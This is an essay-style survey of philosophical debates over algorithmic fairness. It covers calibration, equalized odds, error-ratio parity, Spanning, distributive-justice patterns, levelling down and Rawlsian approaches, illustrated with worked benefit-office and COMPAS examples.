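A defender of calibration could again reply that the committee issues verdicts, not scores. But if someone had to turn each verdict into a probability with no other information, the only calibrated answer would be 84% for an approved man and 27% for an approved woman, which counts being a woman against her. Hedden considers a similar problem with unlabelled coins. If every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance, a calibrated predictor has to use the room. If fairness cannot require both calibration and ignoring people's groups, Hedden is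 inclined to drop the requirement to ignore groups. Hinsch likewise allows gender to count when it is predictive. Using group membership this way is much harder to accept for women whom past sexism has already held back than for coins.

More information would ease the conflict. The women in the example lack experience, which a committee can see in their applications. If experience explains the whole difference between the sexes, a committee that weighs it properly does not need to consider sex. Without such information, supporters of calibration have to accept that a fair estimate may count a person's group against her, which would be classed as discrimination in an audit study.

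### Predictions and decisions

Hedden's claim is about predictions, and he applies it to decisions only indirectly. Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), similarly connects equal predictive accuracy with what officials ought to believe. Beigang, in *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness*, separates the fairness of predictions from the fairness of decisions because the purpose of predictions is accuracy, while the purpose of decisions is to distribute some good. Lazar and Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), also argue that predictive models must meet their own standard of justice, distinct from justice in the decisions people make with them.

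Others deny that a model can be unfair by itself. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) trace unfairness to how people use a model in a particular context, and Hinsch says algorithms are neither fair nor unfair until they become part of a social practice. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because both sides can agree that an official should not rely on estimates that mislead her about one group.

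Calibration does not determine how high the threshold should be, or whether a flag leads to prison or to an offer of help. Hinsch's version constrains more of the decision, since changing a group's threshold usually changes its predictive value. He also adds separate requirements of distributive justice. Hedden allows officials to use different thresholds for different groups if that would make the results more just. He compares this to a congestion charge that is hard on poor drivers. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax. If no such remedy is available, he thinks there can be good reason to change or abandon an algorithm even though its predictions are fair.

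## The view that people with equal claims must run equal risks of error

The benefit office's first tool flags 20% of innocent claimants in the first group and 5% in the second. Innocent people in both groups have an equally strong claim to be left alone, because they have done nothing to justify an investigation. If the office wrongly flags innocent people four times as often in one group, it seems to take their claim less seriously. The flags are equally reliable in both groups, so an inspector can trust them equally, but this doesn't answer the objection, because an innocent person's claim depends on what she has done.

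The argument is most persuasive in criminal trials. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) imagine courts that convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men. They think this would seem unfair even to someone who learned that race was not the cause. According to *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosophers Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil go further and hold that all people, not just all groups, should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also starts from equal error rates to explain how a trial can impose risks fairly.

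### Equality of opportunity

The best-known statement of the view in computer science comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Let Ŷ be the prediction, Y the true outcome and A the person's group. Equalized odds requires that

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)

both for y = 1 and for y = 0. Equality of opportunity is a weaker condition that keeps only the equation for y = 1, where 1 stands for the advantageous outcome, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay must have the same chance of getting a loan in every group, but the condition says nothing about people who would default. For the benefit office, the advantageous outcome is innocence, so equality of opportunity amounts to equal false positive rates.

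Hardt and colleagues prefer both conditions to statistical parity. A bank could satisfy statistical parity by lending to applicants likely to repay in one group and to the same share of applicants, chosen carelessly, in the other. Statistical parity also rules out a perfect predictor if repayment rates differ between the groups, whereas equalized odds always allows one.

A bank can meet either condition without retraining its model. It keeps the scores and sets a separate threshold for each group, though for equalized odds it may also have to decide some cases at random. The resulting tool can be no more accurate in any group than the scores allow in the group they predict worst. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the bank then loses money when it has poor data about a minority, which gives it a reason to collect better data. But equalizing error rates can also harm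 the people being assessed. When the benefit office did so for its first tool by altering flags at random, it wrongly flagged 120 more people in the second group.

### Equal prospects for the equally deserving

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari ask when equal error rates are the right thing to demand. Their principle, fair equality of chances, has three variables. U is the benefit or harm a person gets from the decision, J is whatever justifies giving people unequal amounts of it (need, desert or responsibility, depending on one's theory of justice), and G is a socially salient group, meaning one that matters in many kinds of social interaction, such as a race or a sex. A procedure is fair only if, for any two groups g and g′ and every value j,

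E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j),

where E is the expected value. People who are equally deserving must have the same prospects on average, whatever their group. The principle tolerates bad luck that is spread evenly. If a tool makes more mistakes about people born on odd dates, the result is unjust to those people, but the procedure can still be fair. It is a necessary condition of fairness, and other requirements may apply as well.

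In one of their examples, a city gives cash assistance to keep children in school, and a just outcome is assumed to give the money to all and only the children who would otherwise leave early. U is the cash and J is whether the child would otherwise leave early, so the principle becomes equalized odds. Among children who would otherwise leave early, Black and white children must have the same chance of getting the money, and the same holds among children who would stay anyway.

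The result has a side effect that Loi and colleagues admit is counterintuitive. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 Black children and 200 of 1,000 white children would leave school without the money, and that the city pays 80% of those who would leave and 10% of those who would stay. Of the children it pays, 84% of the Black children and 67% of the white children need the money. Of the children it turns down, 13% of the Black children and 5% of the white children would leave. They accept this because any choice between the measures has some consequence of this kind. The condition would also be hard to check, because a child who gets the money and stays in school might have stayed anyway.

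If its variables are filled in differently, the same principle requires equal predictive values. Loi and colleagues imagine a company that tells amateur drivers whether it is safe for them to try a Formula 1 race. If survival is the only benefit that counts, and the company's recommendation gives a driver a claim to survive, then recommended drivers must be equally likely to survive in every group. This theory of who deserves to survive is far-fetched, as Loi and colleagues more or less concede. In most decisions about loans, jail or benefits, the decision itself is the benefit or harm and a fact about the person justifies it, so in practice the principle favors equal error rates.

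### Equal risks, unequal error rates

The main objection is that a group's error rates depend on how risk is distributed among its members as well as on how officials treat them. The computer scientists Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel made this point in 2018, and the philosopher Robert Long has developed it at length.

Suppose the benefit office knows each claimant's risk of having overclaimed as well as anyone could, and flags everyone above 50%. In the first group, 500 of 1,000 people have a 60% risk, and in the second, 200 of 1,000 do. Everyone else has a 20% risk. The office ignores group membership and treats people with equal risks equally. Yet it flags 200 of the 600 innocent people in the first group (33%) and 80 of the 720 in the second (11%).

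The office could satisfy equalized odds only by treating claimants with the same risk differently. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the least harmful way to do this is to clear a random third of the first group's high-risk claimants and flag a random eighth of the second group's low-risk claimants.

| | One threshold, first group | One threshold, second group | Equalized odds, first group | Equalized odds, second group |
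|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 60% risk | 500 of 500 | 200 of 200 | 333 of 500 | 200 of 200 |
| Flagged at 20% risk | 0 of 500 | 0 of 800 | 0 of 500 | 100 of 800 |
| Innocent people flagged | 33% | 11% | 22% | 22% |
| Overclaimers missed | 25% | 57% | 50% | 50% |

The change spares about 67 innocent people in the first group and exposes 80 in the second. The total number of mistakes rises from 540 to about 633.

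Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that a fair procedure sets thresholds that give everyone's interests their proper weight. If detention does more harm to members of one group, that can justify a higher threshold for them. Equalizing false positive rates also requires different thresholds, but these depend on the groups' base rates rather than their interests. Long gives the example of a program that gives money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. To equalize false positive rates, officials would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants, and so refuse some of them money that equally risky white defendants would get.

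The difficulty remains even if the mistake that matters in this program is a false negative, refusing someone who needs the money, as a defender of equal error rates could argue. COMPAS missed a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. If this program's scores were similar, officials who wanted to equalize false negatives would have to pay white defendants but refuse Black defendants with the same level of risk.

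Long also suggests that the opposite view is so appealing because equal false positive rates look like equal odds in a fair lottery. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are all known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 of them have to stay behind. A fair lottery gives each person a 20% chance of exclusion, and one with worse odds for men would be plainly unfair. But the organizers know that everyone in the lottery is short enough, while an official who decides under uncertainty doesn't know who is innocent, and so can't hold a lottery among the innocent.

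### Filbert's complaint

Long's most direct argument concerns a teacher who grades two discussion sections of 30 students each. In the first section, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section and 20 in the second, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A in the first section get a B (10%), compared with 4 of the 10 in the second (40%). Filbert, one of those four, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

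Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other section, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. If a higher false positive rate gives nobody a reason to prefer another group, nobody can complain of unfairness on that ground, so the procedure isn't unfair to the group. Long adds that if the teacher had graded the first section slightly more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 75% were correct, Filbert should have preferred his own section, although its false positive rate would still have been higher (40% against 15%).

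In the grading example, only a B means the same in both sections, because an A is correct 18 times out of 20 in the first but only 6 times out of 10 in the second. If the teacher applies one standard to every paper but marks down 10% of the papers that deserve an A in the first section and 40% in the second, then, chance aside, the deserving papers in the second section must tend to look weaker. Similarly, the benefit office's innocent claimants in the first group are more likely than those in the second to have files that resemble an overclaimer's.

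This doesn't help Filbert, whose paper would look the same in either section. But a defendant who had grown up as a member of another race might have had a different address and a shorter arrest record. She could therefore have good reason to prefer being in that group, which would make Long's first premise false. Long could answer that the defendant's complaint is about whatever shaped the evidence, and that the false positive rate only reveals it. The dispute is then about whether a procedure is itself unfair when it relies on evidence that makes innocence harder to recognize in one group.

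Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of poor people who would repay a loan but have trouble showing that they differ from their neighbors, because living in a poor neighborhood predicts failure to repay. The philosopher David Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Error rates are the natural way to quantify it, because they measure how often people who qualify for good treatment are denied it.

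Grant also revises equalized odds so that it depends on people's real qualifications rather than on what officials know about them. In a bail decision, a defendant qualifies for release if her real risk is below the right threshold, even if she later reoffends. Hedden's coin case doesn't refute this version, because the predictor's scores match each coin's real chance of heads, so it classifies everyone correctly. The example of the 60% and 20% risks doesn't refute it either if those are real risks of some future act, because everyone above 50% is then rightly flagged. If they are only estimates, some people rated at 60% have a much lower real risk, and fairness depends on whether the tool wrongly flags low-risk people more often in one group.

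A drawback of the revision is that nobody can observe real risks, so an official may be unable to tell whether her procedure is fair, and can act unfairly even when she uses all her evidence well. The revision makes no difference to the overpayment case, because a claimant either has overclaimed or has not. Grant would have to say that the office's single threshold is unfair to innocent people in the first group. That is plausible if poverty has made honest people's files look suspicious, but a similar claim about two discussion sections is much harder to believe.

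Loi and colleagues reply instead that Hedden's rooms and Long's sections are not socially salient groups. Even if fair procedures can have unequal error rates across sections, it does not follow that they can across races. The logic is sound, but it does not explain why a group's social importance should make a harmless difference unfair. Loi and colleagues appeal to intuition on this point, without a deeper argument. Grant's account provides one for many cases, since membership of a socially important group is the kind of thing that affects a person's file.

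Even then, equalizing the rates is probably not the right response. The 100 low-risk claimants in the second group whom the office would flag did nothing to create the problem, and flagging them wouldn't help anyone in the first group prove her innocence.

### Error rates as a warning sign

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman accepts the objection but keeps a role for error rates. She compares the ratio of false positive to false negative rates across groups, and calls equality of these ratios error ratio parity. She argues that a rule for acting under uncertainty can be stated in two ways. A criminal court can require a certain level of confidence before it convicts, or it can aim for a certain balance of mistakes, as in William Blackstone's saying that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If juries convicted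 white defendants only when guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, that would be obviously unfair. Hellman at first suggests that a different balance of mistakes for each race would be unfair in the same way.

She then explains that this appearance can mislead because Blackstone's ratio applies to people against whom there is the same evidence, while error rates cover everyone in a group, including people with much stronger or weaker evidence against them. In the example above, the office's ratio is 33 to 25 in the first group and 11 to 57 in the second, even though it uses the same threshold for both. Hellman concludes that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but are not themselves unfair. Such ratios give officials a reason to check whether the data are accurate and whether the difference in base rates has an unjust origin.

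The kind of error she has in mind came up in *Craig v. Boren*, a 1970s case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. The state pointed out that young men were arrested for drunk driving more often. Justice William Brennan doubted the figures, because the police might arrest reckless young men and escort reckless young women home.

Hellman's preferred remedy is greater accuracy, which may require an algorithm to take race into account. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. With data on race, an algorithm can give this factor weight only where it is informative. Unlike the random flags in the table, this could reduce mistakes in one group without adding any in the other.

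*Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, by Fleisher, extends Hellman's position to fairness measures in general. Fleisher argues that no measure is necessary or sufficient for fairness, because each has counterexamples, but that satisfying one can still be evidence that a system is fair, and violating one can be evidence that it is unfair.

In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, the philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from one group relative to people from another, rather than on the outcomes for each group. They represent this concern in the decision-maker's utility function, where it affects how bad each kind of mistake seems. Suppose an official thinks a needless investigation is as bad as a missed overclaim when the claimant is from the first group, but three times as bad when the claimant is from the second.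 By the rule c/(c + m), she will flag people in the first group when their risk is above 50%, but people in the second only when it is above 75%. With the risks in the table, she would investigate 500 people in the first group and nobody in the second. Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of such unequal concern.

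This explains why the single threshold of 50% seems fair despite its unequal error rates, because it gives everyone's interests the same weight. Hellman would look for the unfairness elsewhere, since she thinks a person's intentions do not determine whether discrimination is permissible. Well-meaning officials who use a tool that works badly for one group are also a problem for the care account, although someone who cared equally about both groups would presumably try to find out whether the tool works badly for either.

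Treating error rates as evidence fits the examples better than treating them as a requirement, but it gives up part of the original claim. An innocent woman in the first group can no longer say that her higher risk is unfair in itself, only that the office owes her an investigation of why it is higher.

### Comparing matched people

Beigang tries to keep both kinds of measure by changing who is compared. He proposes that an auditor pair people from the two groups who are alike in every respect except group membership, then test for equal error rates and equal predictive values among the pairs. The matched groups should have about the same base rate, in which case the impossibility theorems no longer rule out satisfying both measures.

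Suppose that claimants in the example who have the same risk are also alike in their other details. The auditor can then form 200 pairs at 60% risk and 500 pairs at 20%. Within these pairs, the office flags 80 of the 480 innocent people (17%) in each group, and 60% of its flags are correct for both groups, so it passes both tests.

But 300 people from each group have no match in the other. Those from the first group all have a risk of 60%, and 120 of them are innocent. So the comparison leaves out 120 of the 200 people whom the office wrongly flagged in that group, which is most of the errors its members were complaining about. Matching can show whether the office treats similar files alike, but not whether innocent people in one group are more likely to have a suspicious file.

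Beigang would probably not regard this as a loss. He describes an algorithm that has a higher false positive rate for one ethnic group only because it is biased against young people and the group is younger. He doesn't consider the algorithm unfair to the ethnic group. Loi and colleagues think it is unfair to that group, provided the link between age and ethnicity is a lasting feature of the society.

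It may also be impossible to find people who differ only in race or sex. If a bank refuses a Black applicant and accepts a white applicant with a higher income, an auditor who matches applicants by income will not compare the two. But some philosophers hold that lower income is part of what it is to occupy a particular racial position in a society. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, matching by income removes part of what the auditor wants to examine.

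### Spanning

The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart keep equalized odds unchanged but weaken calibration. Their criterion, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the group's lowest and highest scores. If 25% of a group reoffend and every member has a score above 25%, the scores overstate the group's risk and violate Spanning, whatever scores other groups receive. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, because calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate.

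Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. In Nielsen and Stewart's simplest example, one person in a group of three has the predicted trait, and two people in another group of three do. Everyone with the trait gets a score of 2/3 and everyone without it gets 1/3. People with the trait therefore have the same average score in both groups, as do people without it. The base rates, 1/3 and 2/3, equal the lowest and highest scores, so they fall within the range of the scores, as Spanning requires.

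Spanning does not require scores to match actual risks. In the example, everyone with a score of 2/3 has the trait, and nobody with a score of 1/3 does. A score of 0.7 could go with a 90% risk in one group and a 30% risk in another without violating Spanning. Calibration was attractive because it rules this out. Spanning also requires almost nothing of yes/no tools. If a flag counts as a score of 1 and a clearance as 0, any tool that flags at least one person and clears at least one in each group satisfies Spanning.

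Nielsen and Stewart present Spanning as necessary but not sufficient, and they argue that equalized odds prevents companies from exploiting Spanning's weakness. They point out that nobody who assigns scores of 0 and 1 can guarantee equal error rates without knowing who has the trait. But a company could exploit the weakness without that guarantee. If it flagged half of each group by tossing a coin, it would satisfy Spanning, and in large groups its error rates would all be very close to 50%.

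## The view that justice depends on who gains and who loses

A third view treats fairness as a matter of distributive justice and judges a decision rule by the benefits and burdens it distributes. The measures discussed so far leave these out, counting a false positive as one mistake whether it leads to a polite letter or to two months without income. A company that flags people by tossing a coin can equalize its error rates, but how badly it wrongs anyone depends on what happens to the people it flags.

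In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) list four things that must be specified to judge a system by who gains and who loses: what each decision is worth to the person it affects, which groups to compare, which people have equal claims, and which pattern of distribution is just. The principle of fair equality of chances already included the first three, as U, G and J, but assumed that the just pattern is equality.

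### Claims and patterns

Desert and need are two common grounds for a claim to a good. Under a principle of desert, people should get more of a good because of something they are responsible for, such as effort or a contribution. Under a principle of need, they should get more the further they are from some important condition, such as survival or a decent life, whoever is to blame. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a university department that predicts researchers' future h-index, a measure of how much they publish and how often others cite their work. Accurate predictions would be equally useful for applying either principle. The department could invite the 10% of applicants with the highest predictions to job interviews because they deserve it most, and it could offer career support to the 10% of its staff with the lowest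 predictions because they need it most.

The patterns concern how to share a good among people once their claims are known. Equality requires people with equal claims to get the same amount. Prioritarianism requires the largest weighted total of benefits, where benefits to the worse off count for more. Maximin requires making the worst-off as well off as possible, however much others lose. Sufficiency requires everyone to reach some minimum, and inequality above it does not matter. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, take an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If each person got four units, everyone would die, while unequal shares could save eight.

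In the benefit example, suppose a wrongful investigation reduces a person's welfare by 2 units in the first group and 1 in the second, perhaps because fewer people in the first group have savings to live on while the office suspends their payments. Only innocent people have a claim not to be investigated, and both of the office's tools find the same number of overclaimers, so the comparison depends on the innocent people they flag. The table adds an imaginary third tool, which also finds 80% of overclaimers in each group.

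| | First tool | Second tool | Third tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged, first group | 100 | 50 | 55 |
| Innocent people flagged, second group | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Burden on the first group | 200 | 100 | 110 |
| Burden on the second group | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Difference between the burdens | 160 | 20 | 100 |
| Total burden | 240 | 180 | 120 |
| Total if the heavier burden counts double | 440 | 280 | 230 |

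No pattern ranks the first tool above either of the others, but the patterns disagree about the second and third. The second tool is better under equality, because its burdens are closer together. It is also better under maximin, because its heaviest burden is 100 units rather than 110, but a supporter of maximin has to accept 70 more units for the second group to spare the first group 10. The third tool is better under priority, unless the heavier burden counts more than seven times as much as the lighter one. Under sufficiency, the result depends on the limit. If no group should bear more than 150 units, the second and third tools both pass, and the office may use either.

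Judged by desert, the third tool is better if innocence is all that matters, since it harms 65 innocent people and the second tool harms 130. Wielinga's argument from need, in *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, also supports the third tool. It builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that each kind of good has its own proper criterion, so that wealth, for example, should not buy better health care. Wielinga assumes that the criterion for welfare benefits is need. Wrongly withholding something a person needs is a serious harm, so officials should above all keep false positives low. Wielinga then suggests equal false positive rates as the most suitable statistical measure, but the table shows that equal rates can come with many more false positives. The second tool flags 10% of innocent people in each group, while the third flags 11% in one group and 1.25% in the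 other, which is half as many innocent people overall.

### What the common measures assume

Baumann and colleagues show that each standard measure is a special case of their scheme, with its own assumptions about worth, claims and pattern. For example, equal false positive rates give innocent people in both groups the same expected loss only if a wrongful flag does equal harm in both, as in Chouldechova's calculation of extra days in jail. The second tool has equal rates, but the expected losses are 0.2 in the first group and 0.1 in the second.

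A bank that adopts equality of opportunity for men and women makes four assumptions that are open to dispute: that a loan is worth the same to everyone, that only people who would repay have a claim to one, that what happens to defaulters does not matter, and that equality is worth having even if both sexes end up worse off.

Statistical parity can leave members of both groups worse off even when everyone has an equal claim. In a medical example from the same paper, a drug cures cancer but gives some patients serious side effects. Over a year, a patient loses 0.4 of a year of healthy life without treatment, 0.8 with treatment and side effects, and nothing with treatment and no side effects. The drug is therefore worth taking only for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital sets its threshold there. Side effects are more common in a minority group, so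 fewer of its members get the drug. To reach parity, the hospital would have to treat more minority patients, fewer majority patients, or both. If it treated a minority patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects, that patient's expected loss would rise from 0.4 to 0.56. If it treated fewer majority patients, some would miss a treatment they could expect to benefit from.

### Levelling down

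Replacing the first tool with the second doubles the second group's burden, from 40 to 80, but removes 100 units from the first group's. The office could then equalize the burdens at 100 by investigating 20 more innocent people in the second group, which would make nobody better off. If equality means the same expected loss for each innocent person, the office would have to flag 80 more. Philosophers call equalizing in this way levelling down, and they object that anyone who values only equality has to regard it as an improvement. Maximin gives no reason to flag the 20 people, since the heaviest burden stays at 100, and priority gives a reason not to.

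Few egalitarians value only equality, however, so most can say that levelling down makes things better in one respect but worse overall. Sharing a burden can also have practical benefits, because a group that never suffers from a bad tool has little reason to demand a better one. But sharing it demands a lot of 20 innocent people, and it works only if the group has the influence to get the tool replaced.

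Baumann and colleagues suggest a compromise in which groups are equalized only as far as no group ends up worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. If the first tool is the baseline, this permits the third tool but not the second. The second group keeps its light burden even if it never had a special claim to one.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that common methods for making algorithms fair tend to level down. They imagine a screening system that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. A hospital can reclassify some Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, though this leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable, and the hospital can then close the remaining gap only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, so that doctors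 miss more of their cancers. Many methods do both at once, because they look for equal rates with the smallest loss of accuracy, and changing the most uncertain cases in both groups reduces accuracy the least.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the rates of the worse-off group rose and those of the better-off group fell. They acknowledge that this does not prove levelling down, because one group may have to lose for the other to gain, as when a bank has a fixed number of loans. But the usual reports give only the gap between groups, so they don't show which group lost. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose levelling up instead, which sets a minimum standard for every group. For example, a rule that no group's false positive rate may exceed 15% would exclude the benefit office's first tool and allow the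 other two. Levelling up is close to sufficiency and raises the same problem of where to set the limit.

### Approximate justice

Philosophers mostly apply these patterns to individuals, while fairness measures compare groups. Hertweck and colleagues connect the two by pointing out that no real system gives everyone exactly what justice requires. An auditor therefore has to ask how far people's shares depart from the ideal and whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups. On this account, fairness measures cover only the second question, so a tool can pass them and still be far from just. Hertweck and colleagues call departures that fall unevenly "structural injustice", though they mean only what is visible in a single system's data.

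The two checks can give opposite results. In one example from Hertweck and colleagues, every student deserves a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to each member of a small group. Most grades are right, but all the errors fall on that group. In another, a bank clerk grants loans by tossing a coin, which treats the groups alike but ignores who should get a loan. Ideally, the benefit office would investigate every overclaimer and no innocent person. The third tool comes closer to this than the second, but its mistakes are spread less evenly. Hertweck and colleagues leave the balance between the checks to moral judgement. One option, which they find in Rawls, is to rule out every system biased against a group and then choose the most just of the rest.

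Hertweck and colleagues also warn against applying a pattern to group averages. Suppose people need 100 units to live. In one group 95% have 101 units and 5% have 10, and in another 95% have 99 and 5% have 200. The averages are about 96 and 104, so the second group seems to have enough, although 95% of its members do not. It is better to compare the share of each group that reaches the minimum. For maximin, they suggest checking whether members of some groups are more likely to be among the worst-off 5% of the population. The benefit example has the same weakness, since an average loss of 2 units might combine many people who lose an afternoon with a few who lose their home.

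### Local justice

Kuppler and colleagues, like Beigang, separate predictions from decisions, and they use "fairness" for predictions and "justice" for decisions. A prediction is fair if its errors do not depend on any feature of the person, observed or unobserved. Left-handed people would also have a legitimate complaint if a prediction tool worked badly for them, because an institution often has a monopoly on what it distributes, so they could not go elsewhere.

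The decision step falls under what the social theorist Jon Elster called local justice, the principles that particular institutions, such as hospitals and employment agencies, use to allocate particular goods. Kuppler and colleagues discuss equality, desert, need and efficiency. In one of their examples, an institution has two units of a good for three people, who would gain 2, 3 and 4 points of welfare from a unit. An institution seeking efficiency would give the units to the second and third people, who gain the most. One seeking equality of outcome would give them to the first and third, because given where the three people start, this leaves them most nearly equal. One seeking equality of treatment would hold a lottery.

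Kuppler and colleagues claim that fairness and justice, defined this way, never conflict. But if a person's features together determine whether she has the trait, their standard of fairness is like calibration for every possible group, and only a perfect predictor could meet it. Kuppler and colleagues accept that this is an ideal. In practice, some people get worse predictions than others, and in a benefit office those errors lead to needless investigations. Deciding whose errors to reduce first is a question of distributive justice. Separating fairness from justice still permits the remedy that Hedden allows, which is to use a different threshold for some groups. An office can also make its investigations less harmful.

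### Rawls and single decision rules

The best-known version of maximin is Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take precedence over it. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) applies the principle to single algorithms. In one study it discusses, a mortgage model trained for fairness approved 12,494 Black applicants, up from 4,722 under the original model. Their average loan fell from about $258,000 to $164,000, and the overall rate of false positives (here, loans to people who could not afford them) rose by 362%. Under the difference principle, the number of approvals matters less than whether Black applicants are better off after accounting for the harm from unaffordable loans. Buijsman thinks it plausible that they are worse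 off, but the published figures are not enough to establish this.

He concludes that designers should focus on the measure tied to the most harmful kind of error, which he takes to be false positives in lending and false negatives in cancer diagnosis. He tends to recommend equalizing that error across groups, but this does not follow from the difference principle, which concerns how well the worst-off do, not whether they do as well as others. Under that principle, a tool that places burdens of 90 and 10 on two groups is better than one that places 100 on each.

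Scholars dispute whether the difference principle applies to algorithms. Rawls designed it for the basic structure of society, meaning the major institutions that distribute rights, duties and advantages. Michelson (2022), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, considers it an open question whether principles with that scope can support fairness measures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, the principle is also not adequate for the care of people with serious disabilities, which would exclude part of the work of many benefit offices. Gabriel (2022), however, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that the basic structure is made up of sociotechnical systems that AI increasingly shapes, so egalitarian norms apply to AI in those systems. Buijsman defends applying the principle to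 algorithms on the grounds that a society cannot live up to it if only its government follows it.

Gabriel's argument is convincing for a benefit office, which clearly belongs to a major institution, but it does not show that each tool must satisfy the difference principle by itself. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair. To see why, suppose the benefit office must choose between its second and third tools, and a tax office must choose between two tools with the groups' burdens reversed.

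| | Burden on the first group | Burden on the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit office, maximin choice | 100 | 80 |
| Tax office, maximin choice | 80 | 100 |
| Both offices together | 180 | 180 |
| Benefit office, other tool | 110 | 10 |
| Tax office, other tool | 10 | 110 |
| Both offices together | 120 | 120 |

Each office follows maximin, and both groups end up with 180 units when they could have had 120. Maximin applied to the whole society would forbid the choices it requires of each office. This is a strong reason to apply the difference principle to institutions jointly and to judge a single tool by its place among them.

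Rawls's least advantaged are also not the same as a disadvantaged race or sex. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), he gave priority to the total or average benefits of a group at the bottom of society, not just to the single worst-off person. Because being badly off is what places people in that group, its average is less likely to hide rich members than the average of a race or sex. Buijsman therefore advises designers to check the effects on people of low socio-economic status as well as on legally protected groups.

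### Measuring the costs and choosing the pattern

All of these comparisons require measuring how decisions affect people. Buijsman admits that designers often do not know how well off the worst-off are, and that an algorithm's long-term effects are even harder to estimate. Substitute measures can be misleading. For example, Kuppler and colleagues describe a hospital that measures medical need by past spending, and so underestimates the needs of poor patients, who spend less than equally ill patients with more money.

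Rough figures are sometimes enough. The benefit office's second tool is better than its first on equality, maximin and total burden whenever a wrongful investigation burdens a member of the first group more than 0.8 times as much as it burdens a member of the second, so the office does not need to know whether the true ratio is 1 or 3. Choosing between the second and third tools requires a more precise figure. Under maximin, the second tool is better at a ratio of 2, but the third is better at a ratio of 1.4, where the heaviest burden is 80 under the second tool and 77 under the third.

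Even with better figures, someone would still have to choose which pattern of distribution to use. Kuppler and colleagues describe that choice as the result of bargaining between the institution, politicians, the people affected and the wider public, in which both good arguments and power influence the outcome. They also say that a principle is well justified only if its supporters can defend it to everyone it affects. Bargaining can produce a principle that fails this test, because some of the people affected, such as those under investigation for benefit fraud, usually have little bargaining power. Walzer would base the choice on a community's shared understanding of each good, but Wielinga doubts that large, diverse societies have such an understanding of many goods. If nobody raises the question, programmers make the choice when they pick a fairness measure, because every standard measure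 is built on the assumption that the right pattern is equality.

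## The view that the injustice lies in institutions and history

Two hypothetical cities jail the people their prediction tools flag. Each group's predictions, outcomes and error rates are the same in both cities, but the groups' base rates differ in one city because of decades of discrimination and in the other by chance. Fairness measures and a count of who gains and who loses would give the same results in both. Anyone who thinks the difference matters has to look beyond the tool to the history behind its data and the institutions that shaped that history.

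### COMPAS without a racial disparity

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether using COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no difference between Black and white defendants. Several objections would remain. Detaining people for crimes they have not committed arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Jailing many people from one neighborhood also burdens those left behind, and a risk tool may delay deeper reforms of the courts. Narayanan argues that the debate about disparities has drawn attention away from these objections, without arguing that they succeed. The thought experiment shows that equal rates are not sufficient for justice, though they may still be necessary.

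Narayanan's main example outside the courts is hiring. Some companies score applicants from recorded video answers, or from games that measure how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether the scores predict job performance. When journalists tried a video tool called Retorio, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

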